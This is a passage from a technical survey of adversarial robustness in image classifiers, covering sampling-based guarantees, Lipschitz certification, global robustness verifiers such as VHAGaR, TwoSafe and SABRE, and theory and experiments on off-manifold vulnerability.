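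Some of the 19 violations may be false alarms. At the highest confidence levels, only about 130 test images remain, so two counterexamples exceed the 1% limit. Two experimental settings account for 14 of the violations, and Blohm and colleagues suggest that particular validation splits represented the test data poorly. Without those settings, 5 violations remain in 180 runs, which they consider close to 1%. But excluding the worst settings after seeing the results favors the guarantee, and a user would need to worry about this same mismatch between samples and test data.

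Their sampling method makes a mismatch likely. Their supply of photographs was limited, so they repeatedly picked images from a validation set, a fifth of the original training data, and added Gaussian noise. For CIFAR-10, this turned 10,000 images into nearly a million draws, about 99 noisy copies of each. The copies are valid draws from a distribution centred on those 10,000 images, but they contain little information about photographs outside the set. By the formula above, 10,000 independent photographs would support only β ≈ 0.0072, about 72 times the value in the experiment. With p_min = 0.01, the limit on counterexamples would be 72% instead of 1%.

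In 150 runs, the measured radius was the distance at which a gradient-based attack first changed the output. A better attack might succeed at a smaller distance, so this measurement can overstate the true radius. The other 80 runs, all on MNIST, used bound propagation with 31,635 draws and a looser limit of 5%. Those radii are certified, and 78 of the 80 runs were consistent with the guarantee.

### When the inputs change

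The test sample and future inputs may come from slightly different distributions. Their *total-variation distance*, Λ, is the largest difference between any event's probabilities under the two distributions. If one future input in 100 comes from a different source, Λ is at most 0.01.

For ordinary certified accuracy, a shift of Λ lowers the bound by at most Λ. The 58.8% in the first example becomes 57.8% after a shift of one percentage point. The guarantee conditioned on confidence is much more fragile. Blohm and colleagues prove that its limit becomes

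(β + Λ)/(p_min − Λ).

With β = 0.0001 and p_min = 0.01, a shift of 0.1 percentage points raises the limit from 1% to about 12%. At about 0.5 percentage points the limit reaches 100%, so it guarantees nothing, and at 1 percentage point the denominator is zero. The guarantee is fragile because it concerns a rare group. If only 1% of inputs have such high confidence, a shift of 1 percentage point could replace all of them.

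This theorem gives no useful guarantee for the experiments with noisy images. Each pixel in the test images takes one of 256 values, and Gaussian noise almost never produces exactly those values. The two distributions therefore have essentially no images in common, and Λ is about 1. However, the proof only requires the distributions of confidence and radius to be close. This condition is much weaker, which may explain why most runs succeeded.

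A user can reduce the problem by sampling again from the inputs a deployed system receives. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) splits robust error into a stability part and an accuracy part, and only the accuracy part requires labels. Unlabelled inputs are therefore enough to bound how often the classifier is locally robust, but not how often it is correct. The new bound also applies only while the inputs keep coming from the same distribution.

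### When an attacker chooses the starting point

A sampling guarantee assumes that a natural input is drawn at random and that an attacker then perturbs it by up to r. An attacker who can also choose the natural input may avoid the robust ones. If 1% of draws are not robust, an attacker who collects 300 independent natural inputs has a 95% chance of finding a vulnerable one. Reducing the failure rate to one in a million would make the search longer, but the attacker could still deliberately try inputs that the data source rarely produces, such as images with unusual lighting or camera angles.

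The tube result has no such gap, because it covers every point on the manifold, however rare. It still holds if the frequencies of natural inputs change, as long as the inputs all remain on the manifold.

### Is independent sampling a weaker assumption?

Assuming independent sampling restricts where inputs lie less than assuming a manifold does. The distribution can fill the whole cube, its classes can touch, and its shape can be unknown. But independent sampling also requires future inputs to follow the same distribution as the sample, which the manifold assumption does not, so neither assumption implies the other.

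Random sampling is easier to arrange than coverage of the manifold. A random split makes test images representative of a benchmark, but no one can confirm from a finite set of photographs that they cover a manifold. Random sampling is harder in real deployments. For example, 10,000 consecutive frames from one car journey are far from independent, and images from a new city may follow a different distribution.

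The tube result also supports a stronger conclusion than random sampling, which allows exceptions and limits only their total probability. Sampling therefore suits a system whose inputs don't depend on its weaknesses. If an attacker picks the starting image, the stronger conclusion is relevant, but in the example with 20 intrinsic dimensions it needs at least 10^21 certified points, compared with 10,000 for the sampling bound.

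## Verifying robustness over the whole input space

A proof that covers every point of the input space would hold for any starting image an attacker might choose, and it needs no data sample or assumption about the data manifold. Since no useful classifier can be locally robust at every input, the proof has to concern a weaker property, robustness that allows abstention or low confidence (sense 2). A designer can build this property into a network by limiting how fast its scores change. Alternatively, a verifier can check a trained network by searching for two nearby inputs that violate the property or proving that none exist.

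### Lipschitz bounds

A class score f_i has *Lipschitz bound* K_i if it never changes by more than K_i times the distance moved:

|f_i(x) − f_i(x′)| ≤ K_i · ‖x − x′‖ for all x and x′.

The condition applies only to the scores. The predicted class jumps at the decision boundary, so no classifier with more than one output can itself be Lipschitz, as *Lipschitz Thinking* points out.

Suppose class j has the highest score at x. Within distance r of x, f_j falls by at most K_j·r and another score f_i rises by at most K_i·r. Class i therefore cannot overtake class j as long as

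r < (f_j(x) − f_i(x)) / (K_i + K_j).

The smallest of these values over all other classes i limits the certified radius at x. The calculation uses only the scores at x and constants computed once in advance, so certifying a prediction takes hardly more computation than making it. Leino and colleagues certified the whole CIFAR-10 test set in 0.4 seconds, compared with more than ten hours for randomized smoothing.

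To make a network globally robust, they add an output for abstention, with the score

f_⊥(x) = max over i ≠ j of [f_i(x) + (K_i + K_j)·r].

The network outputs class j only if f_j(x) is larger than f_⊥(x), so every class it outputs, other than ⊥, is certified at radius r. Suppose two inputs anywhere in R^d are at most 2r apart and both receive a class other than ⊥. Their midpoint is within r of each, so both certificates fix the original network's output there, and the two classes must be the same.

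The two line segments in the plane are a simple example. Let f_A = −y and f_B = y − 2, where y is the height, so both scores have Lipschitz constant 1. With r = 0.25, the network abstains exactly between heights 0.75 and 1.25, like the abstaining classifier in the first section.

#### Obtaining a useful bound

Nearly every feed-forward network without attention layers has a finite Lipschitz constant, but training does not reveal it, and *LiST* (2026) notes that computing it exactly is NP-hard. Leino and colleagues compute an upper bound by multiplying together the largest factors by which the individual layers can stretch a distance. This bound can be too large. Suppose one layer doubles horizontal distances and halves vertical ones, and the next does the reverse. Together they leave every distance unchanged, so the true constant is 1, but the product is 2 × 2 = 4. In the example with the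 two segments, overestimating both constants by a factor of four would make the network abstain on every natural input.

For a CIFAR-10 network trained in the ordinary way, the product was more than ten million, while the steepest slopes that a search found near test images averaged about 96. Leino and colleagues therefore use the bound during training and count every abstention as an error, which favors networks with wide margins and gentle slopes. This lowered the upper bound to 15.8, and a search found a true slope of at least 11.0.

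This network classified 77.0% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly without abstention. It was both correct and certified on 58.4% at an L2 radius of 36/255, or about 0.14. An attack left 69.2% of the images correctly classified, so between 58.4% and 69.2% are both correctly classified and locally robust. Randomized smoothing certified 64.2%, but each certificate had a small chance of being wrong.

A certified radius depends on the margin relative to the Lipschitz constant, so a small constant alone is not evidence of robustness. Dividing every score by ten divides both the constant and the margins by ten, so no certified radius changes.

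Ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin explain in *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) that more accurate bounds usually require solving large semidefinite programs, a kind of matrix optimization that becomes computationally demanding as networks grow. They reduce the computation by projecting the constraints onto smaller subspaces. Hu and colleagues avoid the estimation problem by building a network from operations that never increase distances, including rotations and shifts of the image, so its Lipschitz constant is at most 1. They scaled this architecture to between one and two billion parameters on ImageNet and improved certified accuracy at an L2 radius of 1 by up to 8% over earlier Lipschitz networks.

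#### A globally robust network can be wrong

A Lipschitz bound holds at every input, but it does not determine where the network will abstain or whether its predictions are correct. A network that outputs the same scores for every input has a Lipschitz constant of zero, yet it predicts the same class everywhere if one score is highest and abstains everywhere if the top scores are tied. Leino and colleagues' ideal is a network that abstains only off the data manifold, but their theorem does not guarantee this.

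A network can make errors on the manifold even when every training point has a large certificate. Suppose the eight training points lie three units apart on each of the two segments. The margin f_A − f_B is 2 at every training point of class A and −2 at every training point of class B, and it changes by at most 2 per unit of distance. Each training point is then robust at every radius below 1. Halfway between the training points (0, 0) and (3, 0), however, the margin can be as low as 2 − 2 × 1.5 = −1. If it is, the network assigns class B to (1.5, 0), a natural input of class A, and this wrong output has a certified radius of nearly 0.5.

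The network in this example can satisfy global robustness for ε = 0.5. Along the segment from (0, 0), it outputs A, abstains from t = 0.75 to t = 1.25, and then outputs B. The Lipschitz bound guarantees this abstaining stretch between the two classes, which the eight certificates alone would not, but it does not prevent the error. To find out how often natural inputs fall in such places, one has to test the network on labelled data.

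### Why global verification compares two runs

Lipschitz certification works best on networks trained for it. Exact verifiers can examine an existing network, but checking all inputs is much harder than checking one ball.

In local verification, the input x is fixed. The verifier runs the network once to find the class of x, then searches the ball around x for an x′ with a different class. In global verification, x and its class are also unknown, so the verifier has to search for a pair of close inputs (x, x′) whose outputs differ. Computer scientists call global robustness a *two-safety property* because a violation consists of two executions of the same network.

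The direct method places two copies of the network side by side and adds the constraint ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε. Each unit in a ReLU network either passes its value on or outputs zero, so a network with n units has up to 2^n patterns to consider, and two copies have up to 2^(2n). For 300 units, the limit rises from about 10^90 to about 10^180. Good verifiers skip nearly all of these cases, but the number they can skip depends on the size of the input region. In a small ball, most units stay on one side of zero, so the verifier has only one case to check for each of them. In experiments with two copies of an MNIST network, *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* reports an average of 17 undecided units out of 2,068 when an eighth of the pixels could vary, and 406 when all of them could.

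Finding a violation can still be quick when the property is impossible to satisfy. Izza and Marques-Silva encoded two copies of each of 13 binarized networks, which are easier to reason about exactly because most of their internal values are restricted to two or three levels. They required every pair of nearby inputs to receive the same class, even when confidence was low. As the theory predicts, the solver found a counterexample for every network, taking between 0.13 and 158 seconds. The networks had 1,100 to 6,244 units.

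### Proving robustness for confident inputs

A global robustness property that a real network might satisfy has to exclude inputs near the decision boundary. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen exclude them by requiring a minimum lead of the top class score over the next one. For a given class and perturbation, their verifier, VHAGaR, looks for the smallest lead δ such that no input with a lead of at least δ can change class. A counterexample with lead c means that δ is above c, while a proof that no input with a lead of c or more can change class means that δ is at most c. VHAGaR tightens both bounds as it runs and can report the current ones whenever time runs out.

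A Lipschitz bound gives an upper limit on δ without any search, because the predicted class cannot change within distance ε of an input whose top score leads every other score by more than (K_i + K_j)·ε. If the Lipschitz bound is loose, this limit can be far above the true δ.

VHAGaR turns the two copies into a *mixed-integer program*, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. A 0-or-1 variable records whether a ReLU unit is active. VHAGaR then adds known relations between the original and perturbed runs, which rule out many combinations. It also runs an attack that searches for highly confident inputs whose class can change. These two additions made it 78.6 times faster than the plain mixed-integer version.

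The experiments cover fully connected and convolutional classifiers for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. The perturbations include L-infinity changes, rotation, brightness changes and covering part of an image. With a three-hour limit, VHAGaR's upper and lower bounds on δ differed by 1.9 on average, compared with 154.7 for Marabou, an established general-purpose verifier. VHAGaR was also 130.6 times faster.

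In one test, Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen measured how confident an MNIST network must be that an image shows a 2 to guarantee that a black square of 3 by 3 pixels at the centre cannot change its answer to 3. VHAGaR found the exact threshold within the limit, while Marabou left a gap of 86.6. Methods that sampled images found violations only up to about a third of the true threshold. Across the experiments, VHAGaR's lower bounds were 9.2 times those from sampling a dataset and 25.6 times those from sampling random inputs. Networks can therefore be fragile at far higher confidence than sampled images suggest, although the vulnerable inputs need not look like digits or clothes.

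#### Confidence as a probability

Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues proposed a related property in 2024, measuring confidence with *softmax*, the standard formula for converting scores into probabilities. If the network assigns an input's predicted class a probability above τ, it must assign the same class to every input within ε of that input. Their method also joined two copies of the network and passed them to Marabou. Marabou handles only piecewise linear functions, so they replaced softmax with an approximation.

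Athavale and colleagues report in their 2026 paper that this method had handled networks with up to 15 ReLU units. They also report that its approximation error grows with the number of classes. With five classes, a probability can be off by as much as 0.40, so the verifier may report violations that do not exist.

Their new tool, TwoSafe, uses a simpler fact. If the top class has probability above τ, its score exceeds every other score by more than ln(τ/(1 − τ)), which is about 2.2 for τ = 0.9. This condition is linear in the scores. With more than two classes, it also admits some inputs whose top-class probability is below τ. These extra inputs can make a proof harder to find, but any proof found is still valid.

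### Tracking the difference between two runs

The larger improvement in TwoSafe comes from following the difference between the two runs through each layer, in addition to bounding each run. If a verifier only bounds each copy separately and then subtracts, it loses the information that the inputs were close. In the toy network from the first section, one hidden unit outputs x₁ − x₂ or zero, whichever is larger. If both copies receive the same input, separate bounds allow this unit's two outputs to differ by as much as 1 in either direction, although the true difference is zero. A verifier that also follows the difference gets zero.

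TwoSafe represents sets of values as *zonotopes*, shapes defined by a centre and by how far one can move from it along fixed directions. It follows one zonotope for each run and a third for their difference. The inputs share most of their movement. For an input between 0 and 1 with ε = 0.1, the encoding is

x = 0.5 + 0.45a + 0.05b and x′ = 0.5 + 0.45a + 0.05c,

where a, b and c each range from −1 to 1. The shared term a moves both inputs across the range, and their difference is 0.05(b − c), which never exceeds 0.1 in size. Every permitted pair has such a representation.

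When the bounds are too loose, TwoSafe splits the problem into smaller ones by dividing the ranges of a, b or c. This leaves a small overlap and keeps every pair of inputs. Cutting the input range in half for both runs would make the verifier miss pairs with one input on each side of the cut.

Each row below gives the lowest tested confidence threshold at which TwoSafe proved, for ε = 0.001, that any input above the threshold keeps its class when perturbed by up to ε, even if the perturbed input has low confidence.

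| Network's task | Inputs | ReLU units | Threshold τ | 2024 method | TwoSafe |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|---|
| Predicting bar exam results | 4 | 7 | 0.6 | 2.2 s | 1.3 s |
| Classifying particles at CERN | 16 | 80 | 0.9 | False counterexample | 0.7 s |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 5 | 300 | 0.7 | No answer in 2 hours | 6,742 s |
| Recognising human activity | 561 | 500 | 0.6 | Out of memory | 1.4 s |

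The activity network is the largest but was among the quickest to verify. Its training penalised large weights, which often makes verification easier, and the tool needed no splitting. TwoSafe also verified this network at ε = 0.01 (1/200 of each input's range) and τ = 0.99 in 2.5 seconds. At τ = 0.6 it found a genuine pair of nearby inputs with different classes, both above the threshold.

Proofs succeed at lower thresholds if a pair counts as a violation only when both inputs have high confidence. The lowest threshold falls from 0.9 to 0.8 for the particle network and from 0.7 to 0.6 for the aircraft network. The aircraft proof at 0.6 took nearly two hours and 168,798 splits.

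The aircraft result covers only a box within the input space, in which three of the five input variables have normalised ranges just 0.05 to 0.08 wide. Athavale and colleagues also found no input in the box that reached the required confidence, so the guarantee may not apply to any input. They did find sufficiently confident inputs for the other three networks. They compare against only the 2024 softmax method, not VHAGaR, so the two approaches are hard to rank.

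#### Splitting on the difference

*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* applies the same idea to the search. Ordinary branch and bound splits a problem according to whether one unit's input is positive or negative. The paper's tool, SABRE, splits according to whether the unit's input is larger in the first run or the second. In a small example, splitting on a single unit bounded the output difference between −0.15 and 0.15, while splitting on the difference between the runs tightened the range to −0.067 to 0.15.

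SABRE proves that one chosen score differs by at most δ between any two inputs that lie in a given box and are at most ε apart. If this holds for every score and an input's top score leads by more than 2δ, moving that input by at most ε within the box cannot change its class.

The SABRE experiments cover 817 problems on networks of 305 to 9,518 units, with time limits from seven minutes to two hours. An earlier tool, RaVeN, solved 115. SABRE, which runs RaVeN first, solved another 204, so about 61% remained unsolved. Splitting on differences worked best for the aircraft networks, where it solved 67 additional problems, compared with 12 for the better of two methods that split on single units. On CIFAR-10 it solved 23, compared with 31, because the differences between the inputs were small and splitting on them helped less.

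For images, these proofs cover only small regions of the input space, despite being called global. In the MNIST and CIFAR-10 problems, the box contains only images within 2/256 to 12/256 of one chosen image, and the pairs being compared are 1/256 to 3/256 apart. The proof covers many starting inputs near that image, but not the other images in the dataset. Only the aircraft problems use the operating ranges from the original benchmark. Networks of nearly 10,000 units can therefore be verified over small regions, but proofs over the whole range of inputs have so far succeeded only on smaller networks.

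### Do meaningless counterexamples matter?

A global verifier can report a violation anywhere in the input space. For an image classifier, nearly all inputs are noise, so the verifier may spend most of its time searching among them and return two almost identical noise images as a violation. An expert would have little reason to consider this a fault, because neither image has a correct class.

The 13 counterexamples for binarized networks are open to this objection because the encoding required only that the images be close and their classes differ, not that either image resemble a digit or an object. For MNIST, the L-infinity limit was 0.62, well above the 0.4 at which small edits can turn one digit into another, so even a pair of recognisable digits would be weak evidence of a fault.

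Izza and Marques-Silva reject certificates at selected points and criticise two weaker forms of global robustness. The first restricts the claim to a finite list of inputs, which makes it achievable, but a classifier would be unnecessary if those inputs were known in advance. The second limits the change in scores, which does not necessarily keep the class the same. They do not conclude that verifiers should look only at sensible inputs.

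The criticism of finite lists is sound if the list is meant to represent all future inputs. Score limits can be defended against their criticism because a large enough lead in score guarantees the class.

They also consider restricting the inputs with explicit constraints. For example, a constraint on a table of personal data could exclude anyone recorded as both elderly and very young. A verifier can use such a rule directly, but they know of no clear way to build an input distribution into an automated reasoner. Constraints are hard to write for images, so Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen accept noise and treat the full input space as a safe overestimate of the meaningful part. A proof over the full space covers the meaningful inputs, but a counterexample may be noise. Noise can also raise the confidence threshold so high that few natural inputs reach it.

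One reply to the objection is that an attacker can submit meaningless inputs, such as static, to a system that accepts any array of pixels. The door lock in the earlier example, which opens for one person's face, is such a system.

This is a good reason to care about how a network handles noise, but it only partly supports global robustness as these verifiers define it. A network that confidently identifies all static as the owner's face is stable on static, so it would pass the check on those inputs and still open the door. To stop this attack, the network has to abstain on meaningless inputs, which is a separate requirement. Stability matters more when every input calls for a sensible response. A collision-avoidance system with five inputs is closer to this case than an image classifier is, because many combinations of the five inputs describe possible encounters between aircraft.

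If the data manifold were known, a verifier could avoid both noise and the extra computation of comparing two runs. For the lower segment in the plane, it would search for a point (t, 0), with t between 0 and 9, and a perturbation of length at most ε that makes the network output something other than A. The correct class is already known, so the search involves only one run of the network. If it found none, the network would be correct throughout the segment's tube, and no δ-cover or individual certificates would be needed. Nobody has a formula that describes the manifold of photographs in this way.

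## Networks trained on data with a known manifold

An experimenter who generates the data has a formula for the manifold and can check whether an adversarial example lies on it. Such experiments also test the tube result's assumption that the training points have certificates of useful radius. Ordinary training often fails to produce such certificates, even when the network makes no mistakes on the manifold. There is a proof of why this happens when the manifold is a flat subspace.

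### Weights that training never changes

Suppose every training input in the plane has the form (t, 0). A hidden unit computes w₁·t + w₂·0, so w₂ has no effect on any training output and gradient descent leaves it at its random initial value. If someone moves an input off the axis, to (t, 0.4), that random value affects the output.

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, prove what follows from this for a network with m hidden units,

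N(x) = Σ u_i · max(0, w_i·x),

where the sign of N(x) gives one of two classes. Each coordinate of w_i starts as a Gaussian random number with variance 1/d. Each output weight u_i is +1/√m or −1/√m at random, and training changes only the vectors w_i. The training inputs lie in a linear subspace of dimension k. Every gradient step adds a weighted sum of training inputs to w_i, so the part of w_i perpendicular to the subspace never changes.

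Take a natural input x and let a be the share of hidden units that are active there, meaning that their input is positive. The slope of N in the off-manifold directions is the sum of the untrained parts of the active units, each multiplied by its u_i. This sum has d − k random coordinates, each with variance a/d, so its squared length is about a(d − k)/d. Melamed and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − e^(−(d−k)/16), the length is at least

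√(a(d − k)/(2d)).

For d = 3,072, k = 20 and half the units active, this lower bound is 0.50 and the typical slope is 0.70. If N(x) = 1 and the slope stays the same, a perturbation of length 1.4 is enough to change the class. For comparison, an input whose coordinates all have size 1 has length 55. The bound doesn't depend on the number of training points, so more data on the subspace would not reduce the slope.

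A steep slope at one point doesn't prove that an adversarial example exists, because other units may switch on or off along the way. A second theorem therefore constructs one. For an input with positive output, the perturbation adds the untrained parts of all units with negative u_i and subtracts those of all units with positive u_i. Random vectors in many dimensions are almost perpendicular, so this raises the input of every negative unit and lowers that of every positive one. The same direction works for every natural input with positive output, and the reverse direction works for the rest. Its length is at most

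8√2 · |N(x)|/b · √(d/(d − k)),

where b is the share of units that are active at x and push the output towards the other class.

The second theorem is much weaker at realistic sizes. With b = 1/4 and N(x) = 1, it guarantees only a perturbation of length 45, almost as long as the input. It also requires d − k ≥ 32(m − 1)·log(m²d). For 3,072 inputs and k = 20, this allows at most eight hidden units. Melamed and colleagues describe this requirement as a limitation of their proof technique.

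These theorems are consistent with the tube result. They apply to every input in the subspace, including the training points, so the training points lack the large certificates that the tube result requires.

### Smaller initial weights and weight decay

If leftover random weights cause the problem, starting with smaller weights should reduce it. When the initial weights have standard deviation β, the off-manifold slope is at most β√(2a(d − k)) with high probability. Melamed and colleagues show that reducing β from the usual 1/√d to 1/(d√2) lowers the slope to at most 1/√d, so an adversarial perturbation would have to be about as long as the input itself.

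This reasoning also uses the slope at one point, but a cruder bound covers the whole off-manifold perturbation. A ReLU unit's output never changes by more than its input does. Adding up the changes over all units shows that a perturbation z perpendicular to the subspace changes N by at most about

β(√m + √(d − k)) · ‖z‖.

With 100 hidden units, d = 3,072 and k = 20, a natural input with N(x) = 1 is therefore safe from off-manifold perturbations shorter than about 0.85 under the usual initialization and about 67 under the smaller one. This guarantee holds for all natural inputs without a δ-cover because it relies on knowing both the subspace and the training procedure. It does not cover perturbations within the subspace.

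L2 regularization, which penalises large weights, has a similar effect. Each training step multiplies the untrained parts by 1 − ηλ, where η is the step size and λ the strength of the penalty, so T steps multiply them by (1 − ηλ)^T. With ηλ = 0.0001 and 3,072 inputs, matching the smaller initialization takes about 44,000 steps.

Melamed and colleagues drew the decision boundaries of networks trained on 7 points on a line in the plane and on 25 points on a plane in three dimensions. With default settings, the boundary passed close to the data in the direction perpendicular to the line or plane. Smaller initial weights or regularization moved it much farther away.

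They also trained three-layer networks on points from a 28-dimensional sphere in 784-dimensional space, and on MNIST digits projected onto 32 dimensions. Reducing the initial weights of the first layer made the networks more robust to off-manifold and unrestricted attacks, but had almost no effect on robustness to attacks confined to the data subspace. The mechanism therefore seems to extend at least slightly beyond two-layer networks.

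### When training does affect the off-manifold weights

Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, object that this mechanism disappears with enough training. Once a network fits its data, further training increases the trained weights without limit, so the fixed random part becomes negligible in comparison. The bound above is consistent with this, since the perturbation grows in proportion to N(x). But Melamed and colleagues calculate that by the time the outputs reach about log²(d), the gradient is smaller than any fixed power of 1/d, so training has effectively stopped. Haldar and colleagues accept that initialization still matters in practice, but they don't think it is the main cause of off-manifold vulnerability.

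In their own model, the data form q clusters with intrinsic dimension k, and each cluster is shifted by its own random vector in all d dimensions. The shift helps identify the cluster, so a network trained to convergence learns to use it, and an attacker can imitate it. The theorem assumes that the cluster centres are nearly perpendicular to one another and that there is little noise within a cluster. If the shifts have variance k/d in each coordinate, an off-manifold perturbation that changes the class has, up to constant factors, a size of at most

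- √(k/q) · √(d/(d − k)) in the L2 norm;
- √(kd · log(2(d − k))) / (d − k) in the L-infinity norm.

For k = 20, going from 784 to 3,072 input coordinates lowers the first expression by only 1% but the second by 46%. As the codimension grows, the L2 bound levels off at about the same order of magnitude as the bound for on-manifold attacks, while the L-infinity bound goes to zero. The difference comes largely from the norms, because a perturbation of fixed L2 length can change each coordinate less when it is spread across more coordinates.

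In simulations with k = 100, the L2 thresholds followed the predicted trend, and the on-manifold share of unrestricted attacks fell as the ambient dimension grew. Smaller initial weights and weight decay helped only slightly. This differs from Melamed and colleagues' result, as expected if training itself produces the off-manifold weights.

Haldar and colleagues then added grey borders to MNIST images. A border 3 pixels wide raises the ambient dimension from 784 to 1,156 without changing the distance between any two images. Wider borders made the networks less robust in both norms, although the L2 effect levelled off. This is evidence that codimension matters, but it doesn't show which of the two explanations is right. In a fully connected first layer, a constant border would leave nearly all directions in the border weights untrained, as in the earlier theorem. The networks they tested were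 convolutional and reused the same weights across the image, so neither theorem applies directly.

They also trained networks to distinguish dogs from churches at resolutions of 64, 128 and 320 pixels per side. The estimated intrinsic dimension stayed at about 30, but the networks became more vulnerable to L-infinity attacks as resolution rose. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) reports a similar trend. On one of its datasets, the average squared change per pixel needed to cause any wrong output fell from 0.000667 at 64 pixels per side to 0.0000432 at 400. The typical change to a pixel was about a quarter as large, but because the larger images have 39 times as many pixels, the total L2 length of the perturbation rose by about 60%. The paper leaves open whether high-dimensional geometry, the data or the networks caused the trend.

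### Circles and planes

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell varied the codimension while keeping the manifold densely sampled. Their first dataset was two concentric circles with radii 1 and 3 and 1,000 random training points on each. The separation radius is 1 at every codimension. They trained networks with one hidden layer of 100 units, attacked them with perturbations of bounded L2 norm, and repeated each experiment 20 times. Robustness fell steadily as the codimension grew, even though the extra coordinates were zero in every training input.

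The mechanism Melamed and colleagues describe applies here even though the circles are curved. Both circles lie in the same plane, so ordinary training never changes the weights on the other coordinates.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also measured the angle between each perturbation from a one-step gradient attack and the normal space, the set of directions perpendicular to the manifold. They take the small angles as evidence that attacks move points off the manifold. But when the codimension is high, most directions are close to the normal space, so the measured angles need to be compared with those for random directions, which can be calculated.

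| Codimension | Attack perturbations within 10° of the normal space | Random directions within 10° |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 88% | 11% |
| 10 | 97% | 41% |
| 100 | 96% | 92% |
| 500 | 93% | over 99.9% |

At codimensions 1 and 10, the adversarial perturbations are clearly more aligned with the normal space than random directions would be. At 100 the difference is small, and at 500 the perturbations are less aligned than random directions. The high-codimension results are therefore weak evidence about what the networks learned.

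#### Adversarial training with denser samples

The second dataset consists of two square planes with sides of length 20, placed 2 apart. The training points form a grid on each plane, and the test inputs are the centres of the grid squares, as far as possible from the training points. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell trained networks on perturbations of length up to 1, using grids of three densities.

The grids contain 450 training points in total and form a 1-cover. Each test input is exactly 1 away from its nearest training points, so any step off the plane takes it outside every radius-1 ball around a training point. As expected, the networks had adversarial examples at distances below 1, and these became easier to find as the codimension grew.

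Grids of 1,682 and 6,498 points give covers with δ = 0.5 and δ = 0.25. If the network were correct in the ball of radius r = 1 around every training point, it would also be correct in a tube of radius √(r² − δ²) around the manifold, whatever the codimension. That radius is 0.87 for the first grid and 0.97 for the second. In the experiments, denser grids helped mainly at low codimension, and Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2019) report no notable improvement in robustness at high codimension. Gaps between the balls can't explain that, so the networks must often have been wrong inside the balls around the training points.

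A likely reason is that the attack used in training missed errors. In a two-dimensional version of the experiment, the gradient of the trained network's loss was almost zero near the data. The training attack made little progress there because its steps depend on the gradient's size, and two other attacks that ignore it were more effective. Adversarial training on a ball is therefore weaker than certifying robustness on that ball, even when the manifold is flat and well sampled.

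A nearest-neighbour classifier with only 450 training points made no errors under the same attacks. The comparison is fair even though the attacks targeted the networks. The two grids are mirror images, as in the example with two segments, so no perturbation shorter than 1 can cross the nearest-neighbour boundary.

No such proof supports a similar comparison on MNIST. The nearest-neighbour classifier kept 78% accuracy at an L-infinity radius of 0.5, while the adversarially trained network's accuracy fell to zero, but the attack had targeted the network. An attack designed for nearest neighbours fooled that classifier but not the network.

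#### Training on Voronoi cells

The theory gives a reason to replace the balls with Voronoi cells, which together fill the whole tube. In their 2019 paper, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell let the training attack move a training point anywhere that is closer to its original position than to training points of other classes. To save time, they check only the ten nearest points in each of the other classes. The method does not require choosing ε in advance, because the region is large where the classes are far apart and small where they are close.

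They scored each network by its average accuracy over a range of perturbation sizes. On the planes, the new method raised this score from 0.94 to 0.99 at codimension 10 and from 0.87 to 0.92 at codimension 500. The score still fell as codimension increased, even though the permitted region contained the whole tube. This again suggests that the training attack misses some errors in the region.

On MNIST, the Voronoi-trained network classified 76.3% of images correctly at an L-infinity radius of 0.4, compared with 2.6% for a network trained with the older method at radius 0.3. This comparison favors the Voronoi method because the older network never trained on such large changes. When trained at radius 0.4, the older method scored 0.76 over the whole range, against 0.81 for Voronoi cells. Tramèr and colleagues found that some changes at radius 0.4 turn one digit into another, so higher accuracy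 is not always desirable. On CIFAR-10, both methods scored 0.29, and the Voronoi-trained network was less accurate on natural images. The robustness results all come from two fairly simple gradient attacks, so stronger attacks might lower them.

### Concentric spheres and errors on the manifold

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) found a different kind of failure. Their two classes were concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. They trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each on 50 million points, and it made no errors on another 20 million.

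They then attacked the network while keeping each perturbed input on its own sphere, so every adversarial example was a possible natural input. On the inner sphere, the nearest error the attack found was on average 0.18 from a random input, whereas the closest pair among 10,000 random inputs was 1.25 apart. Few inputs could therefore have had a certified radius much above 0.18, so certifying random inputs would have exposed the problem, which ordinary test accuracy did not show.

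A simpler network shows how such errors can be both rare and close to most inputs. It squares the outputs of its hidden units and adds them up, so its decision boundary is an ellipsoid,

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + ... + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² = 1,

where the z_i are the input's coordinates after a rotation. The network is perfect only if every α_i lies between 1/1.3² ≈ 0.59 and 1. For a random point on the inner sphere, each z_i² is about 1/500, so the sum is close to the average of the α_i, and individual values that are too high or too low cancel out. But at a point on the i-th axis, the sum is α_i alone. After training on a million points, at least 325 of the 500 values were outside the correct range, yet 20 million random tests still produced no errors. When Gilmer and colleagues supplied fresh training points throughout, the same kind of network learned a perfect boundary.

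They also trained 60 networks of three designs. For networks whose error rate was large enough to measure, the average distance to the nearest error was close to the largest that any classifier with that error rate could achieve. Moving the errors without reducing their rate would therefore not have made these networks much more robust.

#### Why the experiments differ

The spheres differ from the circles and planes in both dimension and sampling density.

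| | Circles | Planes | Spheres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic dimension | 1 | 2 | 499 |
| Codimension | up to 500 | up to 500 | 1 |
| Separation radius | 1 | 1 | 0.15 |
| Distance from a natural input to the nearest training point of its class | at most about 0.07 | at most 1, 0.5 or 0.25 | typically about 1.2 on the inner sphere |
| Where the attacks found errors | off the manifold | off the manifold | on the manifold |

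The distances for the circles and spheres are estimates for random samples of the sizes used in the experiments. On the circles, training points surround every natural input, so the network is unlikely to make mistakes on the manifold. On the spheres, 50 million points are extremely sparse. Even with perfect placement, it would take more than 10^260 training points to put every input on the inner sphere within 0.3 of one.

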